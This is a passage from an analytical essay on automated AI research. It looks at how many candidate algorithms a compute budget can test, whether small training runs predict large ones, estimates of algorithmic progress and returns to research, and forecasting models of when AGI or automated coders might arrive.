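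OpenRSI, a benchmark project with partners at several universities, is preparing a pre-training task that allows 18,432 H100-hours per run, about 1,500 times RSI Bench's limit. That could show whether agents do better when they can run larger experiments. But to measure invention, researchers also need to test agents on a discovery that isn't in the model's training data. SDPO met that condition for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1, so researchers need a new unpublished discovery to test each new generation of models.

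## How many candidates can be tested, and whether small tests predict large runs

The largest site in August 2026 could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The number of candidate algorithms a project could test with that compute depends on the size of each test. One percent of it would cover tens of millions of tests if a small language model is enough to judge a candidate, but all of it would cover only one test if each candidate needs a full training run.

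### The smallest and the largest tests

A model with 124 million parameters, the size used in the NanoGPT speedrun, should train on about 2.5 billion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Speedrun contestants now need only about 3 × 10¹⁷, so 10¹⁸ is a reasonable round figure for a small test. One percent of the compute budget, 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cover 70 million such tests, about 50,000 times as many candidates as ASI-Evolve generated. Each test would take an H100 about 20 minutes, and the whole site could finish all of them in a day.

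A proposal from forum debates about when AGI will arrive is at the opposite extreme. It starts from the worry that current network designs lack something AGI needs. If so, a project would have to search for better building blocks and better ways to connect them, and for better ways to combine several networks and other software into one system. Programmers would build a library of every technique in the AI literature, and the best systems found so far would choose which combinations to try next. Each candidate would be a complete attempt at AGI, scored on a large set of tasks that many people fail. In the proposal's example, a million candidates all fail, some less badly than others.

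A million runs of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP each would take 7 × 10³³ FLOP in total, or about 190,000 years on Colossus 2. That total is 35,000 times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. It falls between Cotra's genome and medium-horizon anchors, each of which is an estimate of the compute needed to train a single model.

The number of candidates is only an illustration, and the same proposal accepts that almost any design with the essential parts and enough compute might succeed. But with a million candidates, each test would have to be small. A project that spent 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch's figure for 2030, could give each candidate 2 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The search is possible only if runs of that size are enough to tell a promising AGI design from a poor one.

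### A ladder of tests

A project can test many candidates in small runs and retest only the best at larger sizes, as the search that found Lion did. Suppose each stage uses 100 times as much compute per test as the one before, and only the top 1 percent of candidates move on until ten are left.

| Candidates | FLOP per test | FLOP for the rung | Shortest time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ | 2.4 hours |
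| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 2.4 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2.4 hours |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 day |

The first four rungs each use the same amount of compute because the number of candidates falls as fast as the compute per test rises. The whole ladder takes 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2 percent of the final run. The upper rungs would take longer than the table shows, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can't use a tenth of the site efficiently.

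This saving is useful only if the small tests don't eliminate good ideas. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) provides some evidence from more than 20,000 training runs, which tested whether small models rank sets of training data in the same order as large ones. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates (the size of the optimizer's steps) and above 0.92 with much lower ones.

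Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and only one candidate in a thousand would beat a given idea in a large run. If the correlation is 0.75, the idea has about an even chance of reaching the top 1 percent in a small run. If it is 0.92, the chance is about 90 percent. The ladder has three cuts to 1 percent. If each cut carried the same risk, the idea would survive all three about one time in eight at the lower correlation and almost three times in four at the higher one. Changing the learning rate in the small tests could therefore help as much as testing six times as many candidates.

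In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 published changes to the transformer at Tencent, using models with 1.2 billion parameters. They repeated 12 of the tests with 3 billion parameters, which took about nine times as much chip time per run. At the smaller size, six changes seemed to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of changes tested. One of these, HybridNorm, became unstable at the larger size in all three attempts.

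All nine changes that finished training at the larger size had effects in the same direction as at the smaller size. But the ranking of the helpful ones did not carry over, with a correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes. The differences among them were small, so chance could account for much of the reordering, but a cut to the top 1 percent depends on this ranking. It would be safer to promote every candidate that clearly helps and use more compute on the next rung.

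Zhao and colleagues also used the same training settings for every change, so HybridNorm might have worked with settings tuned for it. Researchers using a ladder will make this kind of mistake repeatedly if they don't adjust the settings for each candidate.

### Improvements that grow with scale

The survival odds are calculated as if ideas failed at random. But an idea that makes small models worse and large ones better would fail the first round of tests every time, and so would all its variants, no matter how many the search generated.

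Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for such ideas by training a small version of GPT-2 at two sizes. They distinguished compute-independent improvements, which help at every size, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain of each change. A figure below 1 means training needed more compute with the change than without it.

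| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps internal signals at a steady size) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus a more efficient attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

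A search at the smaller size would have discarded both attention designs, even though they nearly broke even at the larger size. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so those changes may not be independent of compute after all. The two sizes are too close together to show whether either trend continues.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an Epoch AI newsletter article about the same study, estimated from the literature that compute-dependent advances such as the transformer account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far. Josephson also concluded that researchers need large amounts of compute to develop and confirm these advances.

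Critics replied that the biggest advances on Josephson's list all began in small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues collected figures that support this. The basic transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, while the best earlier system for translating English into French had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A test only slightly larger than those on the bottom rung of the ladder would have shown a more than 20-fold gain. Multi-query attention is also a poor counterexample because its purpose is to make finished models run faster, a benefit that can be calculated from memory use but doesn't show up in training loss at any size.

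Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, raised a related objection, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answered that leading companies now consider experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s small. A hundred H100s perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day, which is far more than the smallest tests use but less than a millionth of the final run.

### How fast the gains grow

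Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's advantage changes with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The results fit two curves, where C is training compute:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which is proportional to C^0.28, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. The gain is about 7 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and 26 for one trained with 10¹⁸. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimate that switching to early transformers gives a gain of 352.

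This gain depends strongly on scale, but a test of 10¹⁸ FLOP would have clearly shown it. The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, far below anything the team measured. If they hold that far down, a search like AutoML-Zero, which gave each candidate a few million FLOP, would have selected the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between parameters and data, and the benefits of both grow with scale. The total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two curves' exponents by a quarter moves it to between 485 and 35,860, and the ICML version of their paper gave 6,930. The two changes account for most of the progress in every case.

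By contrast, the earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the exponents had changed over time and judged the effect negligible. It used published models that differ in many ways at once, which makes a change in exponents hard to separate from the other differences. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence about the transformer, though they rely on extrapolation from runs much smaller than those they are meant to explain. In February 2026, Epoch AI also accepted that much of the measured progress might come from a few scale-dependent changes, and that most might come from better data.

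Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect. They counted *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the design's benefit grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

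*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another possible reason for the pattern: companies found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning larger runs. A project with fixed compute might instead look for and find algorithms that make better use of small runs. That would make progress possible without more chips, but nobody has yet tried it on a large scale.

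### What small runs tend to find

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that covers almost exactly the compute range of the ladder's bottom rungs. They combined model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained each combination with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 per year.

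That is about half the threefold yearly improvement that Barnett assumes. Over six years, the slower rate multiplies efficiency by 15 and the faster one by 729. Patel and Han think part of the gap comes from improvements that help only in larger runs or with longer texts. They also left out better tokenizers and new sources of data, so scale can't explain the whole gap.

A search confined to small models would probably make its largest gains by improving the data, and these gains may be the least likely to hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so training on low-quality text hurts it a lot. A large model can learn from more of its training text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough.

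An unfavorable case would be a new design whose gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's, but which only breaks even with existing methods at 10²⁰ FLOP. In a test of 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would look 3.6 times less efficient than existing methods, so the ladder would discard it. In a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, its gain would be almost 160-fold. No known algorithm fits this description, but a search that discards such designs at the start would miss any that exist.

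### Extrapolating to larger runs

A scaling law, such as the curves for the LSTM and the transformer, lets researchers predict how a large run will perform from several small ones. The imaginary design would look about 13 times less efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 7 times at 10¹⁷ and 3.6 times at 10¹⁸. The gap clearly shrinks as compute grows, and the two smaller runs add only 11 percent to the compute needed for the test. OpenAI used this method to predict aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

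Extrapolation also magnifies errors. The three small runs span only two orders of magnitude of compute, while the full range from 10¹⁸ to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP spans almost ten, so any error in the change measured across the small runs becomes about five times as large. Among ten million candidates, thousands would show a promising trend by chance. Such a trend is therefore a good reason to test a candidate again, but not to choose it for the final run.

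An expensive mistake of this kind has already happened. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small runs to work out how to divide compute between more parameters and more data, and their rule favored parameters too heavily. Later researchers traced the error to the small scale of the runs, parameters left out of the count and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the rule with their model Chinchilla, the source of the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter.

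In small runs, the two rules give almost the same result. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching to the corrected rule is 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and nearly 1,000 at 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the largest of these sizes, the old rule would give about 760 trillion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, while the corrected rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 7.6 trillion parameters and 150 trillion tokens. A developer would have noticed the difference long before reaching that size, but only by running larger tests.

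### Choosing settings without full-size tests

A candidate also needs suitable hyperparameters, and the best values change as a model grows. Trying eight learning rates at full size would take eight full runs. Developers instead use *hyperparameter transfer*, in which they find the best values for small models and use those to calculate the values for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 network widths, using 5 percent of the normal amount of data, so each set of eight took less than half the compute of one normal run. They fitted a curve to the best rates and used it to estimate the best rates for other sizes. Another approach rescales parts of the network as it grows so that the same learning rate stays close to optimal. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites evidence that several ways of rescaling allow this.

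If the transfer works better for one method than for another, the comparison is unfair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes this problem with Muon, the optimizer that came out of the speedrun. Published estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW range from 1.1-fold to 3-fold. One team that reported a twofold gain had given AdamW an unusually low learning rate, and others had compared the optimizers after short training runs, which may favor Muon. An automated search that tuned its candidates better than its baseline would repeat this error millions of times.

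Muon is nevertheless the best example of an idea that moved from a small test to large models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), from Nvidia, matched the size of the updates so that each optimizer had a comparable learning rate, then trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP, a related optimizer, consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse with batches that large. A 124-million-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens would get only 25 updates at that batch size, so a test that small couldn't have revealed this advantage.

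Ideas often transfer well between models that are closer in size. According to METR (2026), contestants on the speedrun's second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters, made most of their progress by scaling up ideas from the smaller track. But the best value for some settings changes quickly with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating the data 36 times worked better than repeating it 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 repetitions were clearly better for a model with 80 million. This matters because training runs in the 2030s may have to reuse their data.

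### How laboratories divide their compute

Spending by companies that train leading models gives some idea of how far they trust small tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released.

At $2 per H100-hour and 20 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a test of 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about $3. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything other than its final runs would have paid for 1.6 billion such tests, but OpenAI plainly didn't use the money that way. That $4.5 billion was nine times what it spent on final runs, while the ladder costs 2 percent as much as the final run.

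The $4.5 billion paid for synthetic data, unreleased models, and trial runs to find problems before a large run begins, so the ladder probably has too few large tests. No published figures separate these items, so we can't tell how much of the money went to searching for better algorithms.

The split is also uncertain. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, though the true values are unlikely to be all at the low end or all at the high end.

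The ratio is also smaller in FLOP than in dollars. If experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, a ratio of nine to one in spending becomes 4.5 to one in FLOP. At this ratio, a company would need about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of other work for a final run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that other work in ten months.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy methods that already work. Denain and Wu's estimates support this only weakly. MiniMax devoted more than twice OpenAI's share to final runs, but Z.ai's share was only slightly larger than OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. An AGI project that needed a new kind of algorithm would have nobody to copy, so OpenAI's ratio is probably the better guide, and the true ratio could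 be higher.

The budget for experiments has grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and puts the company's total compute commitment for 2026, including serving users, at about $50 billion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. In the feasibility condition, the expense of running these models is part of the cost of each candidate, since a model has to generate an idea and write the code before anyone can test it. On the bottom rung, where a test costs $3, running the model could easily cost more than the test.

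### Scoring general capability

All these calculations assume that a test produces a useful score. Loss suits a search well because every token of the test text provides a measurement. In the speedrun, repeated runs of the same recipe give nearly the same loss, so a few runs can be enough to detect very small improvements.

Tests of ability give much less information per question, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose two models each get about half the questions right, and one's true accuracy is half a percentage point higher. If the models answer different sets of questions, each must answer about 80,000 before the gap is twice the standard error. That is feasible for multiple-choice questions but not for tasks that take a day or a month.

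Small models also fail most of the tests that matter. On a four-choice test of advanced knowledge, a model with 124 million parameters would score close to 25 percent whatever its design, so the search could not use the score to choose between designs. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) studies how to find a score for a model with 1 billion parameters that predicts the reasoning ability of one with 32 billion. Such a score has to be developed using existing models, so it may not work for a new kind of algorithm, where an AGI search would need it most.

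Loss can be a badly misleading substitute for ability tests. Zhao and colleagues found that sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the average score on 12 tests by 16 percentage points. Another change they tested raised the loss by 3 percent and lowered the score by 6 points. A ladder that ranked candidates by loss would have placed both close to the baseline. Losses are also comparable only when measured on the same text with the same tokens, and low loss on one kind of text may be a poor predictor of loss on another. Patel and Han therefore had to use ability tests, which are noisier, and the extra noise may explain why one newer recipe scored worse than GPT-2's.

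Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which is harder still to test on a small model. The model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward it, and a very small model may never succeed. Forethought found no clean measurement of how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute. Such a measurement would be hard to make because the result depends on every earlier stage of training.

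The forum proposal avoids these problems by assuming a set of tasks on which only AGI would score highly. Nobody has such a set, and a search guided by a substitute could find a system that scores well but isn't AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving a training benchmark, from broad ones, such as learning efficiently in an unfamiliar environment. They think AI systems may keep making narrow progress without broad progress, although a narrow search could happen to find an algorithm with broad effects.

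Testing efficient learning directly would require much larger runs than the smallest ones on the ladder. Cotra estimated that training a model to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If no smaller test could reveal that ability, a budget of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cover 350 candidates, with nothing left for the final run.

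## How compute growth and algorithm discovery turn into dates

A project that can't train AGI with this year's chips and algorithms can wait for better ones. If both improve at steady rates, the length of the wait is a simple division:

years to threshold = orders of magnitude missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The missing orders of magnitude are the gap between the effective compute of today's largest training run and the amount AGI needs. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (0.70 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms). At that rate, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 6 ÷ 1.18, or about 5.1 years.

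If compute growth slows to twofold a year, closing the same gap takes 7.7 years. If automated search raises algorithmic progress to tenfold a year while compute keeps growing fivefold, it takes 3.5 years.

Six orders of magnitude is a plausible size for the gap. At Barnett's rate of algorithmic progress, the largest training runs of 2026 are 4.6 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and 8.2 short of the long-horizon anchor. Training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor in one year, the medium-horizon anchor in 3.9 years, and the long-horizon anchor in 6.9 years.

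These calculations assume that compute can keep growing fivefold a year. After 5.1 years, the largest training run would use 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 17 times what Nesov projects for 2031. If compute instead follows Nesov's projection, in which growth slows after 2028, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude would take about 6.7 years.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Compute growth is fairly well measured. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth may have slowed recently, since Nesov's estimate for 2026 is only 2.6 times the compute of Grok 4 in 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, compute growth within Epoch's interval would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in 4.8 to 5.6 years.

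The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, these estimates put the threshold 3.5 to 6.9 years away.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold |
| Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5-fold (700-fold in total) |
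| Pre-training, from published models | 3-fold |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

The estimates differ partly because the lower figures cover only pre-training, while the highest also includes later stages, where much of the recent progress has happened. Running costs have fallen even faster. According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for some of that drop, and a model that is cheap to run isn't necessarily cheap to train.

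The available data are also weak. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, so recent estimates rely on guesses about the size of each run. The threefold figure relies on older data, comparing the compute and loss of published models over time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this kind of estimate is biased if developers choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithm is and the data don't fully record the algorithm's quality. For example, the estimate might credit compute with improvements that came from the algorithm.

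The first two rows of the table come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of some algorithms grow with the size of the run. This is a problem for the simple sum, which treats the two growth rates as independent. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well. If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the rate for small models, closing the gap of six orders of magnitude would take 12.6 years instead of 7.7.

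### What happens when ideas get harder to find

The sum also treats faster progress as permanent, although research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists apply to many kinds of research:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and it falls when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The *returns parameter* r, which is λ ÷ β, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

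In a simple case, λ and β are both 1, so r is 1. If effort triples every year, efficiency eventually triples every year too. Suppose a new search system doubles effort once, and effort then keeps tripling each year. Algorithms are 5 times as efficient after one year instead of 3, and 53 times as efficient after three years instead of 27. The lead levels off at a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. A one-time doubling of all research on algorithms therefore brings the threshold only about three months closer.

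To keep algorithms improving tenfold a year, as in the 3.5-year case, research effort would also have to grow tenfold every year, or about 3,400-fold in total. No company could hire that many people, so this pace would be possible only if AI did the research and each improvement added to the supply of AI researchers.

### When AI does the research

If AI systems could do everything human AI researchers do, a company could use its chips to run them as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a workday. At that rate, the chips could do as much work each day as 20 million researchers. This figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much compute to run as today's.

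If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a first doubling that takes one month, assuming a fixed number of chips and λ = 1. If their example is extended to 20 doublings, or six orders of magnitude, the result depends heavily on r.

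| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 91 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 5.5 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Even with r at 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in the first year. Progress could therefore be very fast that year even as it slowed, and a project that needed only one or two more orders of magnitude might get them.

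Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with values from past research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If their calculation is extended, efficiency would be up six orders of magnitude after 19 months and infinite shortly afterwards. That is impossible, and they warn that the equation breaks down at such speeds. Some problems have to be solved in order, and chip speed is limited.

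Training time is a more immediate limit. A large run can take three months or more, while the later doublings in these examples take weeks or days. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training, so each generation could take less time than the last. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model.

The assumption that effort grows in proportion to efficiency is also doubtful before full automation. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has one parameter for how much research AI does per unit of compute and another for how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. It treats tasks as complements, so extra work on one is a poor substitute for work on another. Making AI researchers more efficient therefore helps little while people still have to do an essential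 part of the work, but a more capable system could help a great deal by taking over that part.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort over the same years. They often measure effort by counting the people who published papers in the field. Ho and Whitfill used this approach in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1.

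Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r from several areas of computing. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements these figures leave out. Better post-training might double r, and so might new capabilities that efficiency doesn't measure. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, but the upward adjustments behind it are rough judgments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more cautious and gives roughly even odds that such feedback would accelerate progress.

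The historical estimates may be too high. The compute available to researchers grew rapidly during the same period, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra chips, which a project with fixed compute wouldn't have. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, because the count depends on how the field is defined. The evidence makes acceleration plausible but isn't enough to determine whether the true value is above or below 1.

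Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, adds 6.5 points. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

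Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9 percent, well below the 15 percent threshold. The shortfall may be larger, because the gain was self-reported and engineering is only part of research. But each new point seems to help more than earlier ones did, and the threshold would fall to 8 percent, just below the reported gain per point, if the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range.

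### Compute as a bottleneck

Millions of AI researchers might still achieve little if they had to wait for experiments. Economists describe this with a production function in which one input can only partly replace another. With K for research compute and L for the work of human and AI researchers, it is:

output = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, sets how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. If K stays at 1 while the number of researchers, L, grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and output only doubles, to 2.

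| Researchers multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 320,000 |

The limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. So a bottleneck could allow a large speed-up before it eventually stops acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of the choices made by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. With σ at 2.58, acceleration requires only that r be above 1.

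Their second specification counts experiments near the size of the largest training run, rather than FLOP. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. If σ is anywhere below 1, progress could accelerate with fixed compute only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

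The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, and applied it to every company in every year. This matters most for the second estimate, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

Tom Davidson replied that acceleration might be possible even if researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so neither becomes a bottleneck. Progress then accelerates if λ is 1 and β is below 1.

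This works if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative, because a better algorithm lets researchers run them with less compute. But if researchers have to test each idea near the size of the largest run, efficiency doesn't help, because the developer uses the same gains to make the largest model more capable. If the number of chips is fixed, an experiment that needs a tenth of them still needs a tenth after the algorithm improves. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well results from small runs transfer to large ones. If AI researchers learn to predict large runs from ever smaller ones, they can get more useful experiments from the same compute.

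### Three models of when AGI arrives

Davidson's compute-centric model, also called the Full Takeoff Model, combines most of these pieces, and Epoch's GATE takes a similar approach. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both estimate the training compute for AGI from comparisons with the brain, as Cotra did. They divide AI research into many tasks and assume that the effective compute needed to automate all of them is much greater than the amount needed to automate the first 20 percent. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises, but ideas get harder to find and researchers still need compute for experiments.

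With Davidson's original settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the newer rates move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. In models of this type, changing the assumed growth rates can evidently move the date by about a decade.

The AI Futures Model instead sets the requirement by extending METR's time-horizon trend to an *automated coder*, a system so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The model then estimates how quickly AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. More coding help matters less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments.

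Its developers had published an earlier model with AI 2027, their 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. For a similar milestone, a superhuman coder, the new model moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031. They attribute the five years to these changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
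| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a separate input | About 1 year |

The second change partly corrected a mistake in the earlier model, which had treated a doubling of research speed as permanent and left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better modeling changed the developers' views more than new evidence did.

The shape of the time-horizon trend matters even more. The developers expect each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the last, since AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, found that assuming each doubling takes the same amount delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this one assumption could move the date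 from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33, predicts that 99 percent of AI research will be automated in about 2032.

The dates moved again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of Eli Lifland, another developer, went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now assumed that time horizons were doubling faster, based on METR's newer measurements. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, a judgment prompted by a single impressive model.

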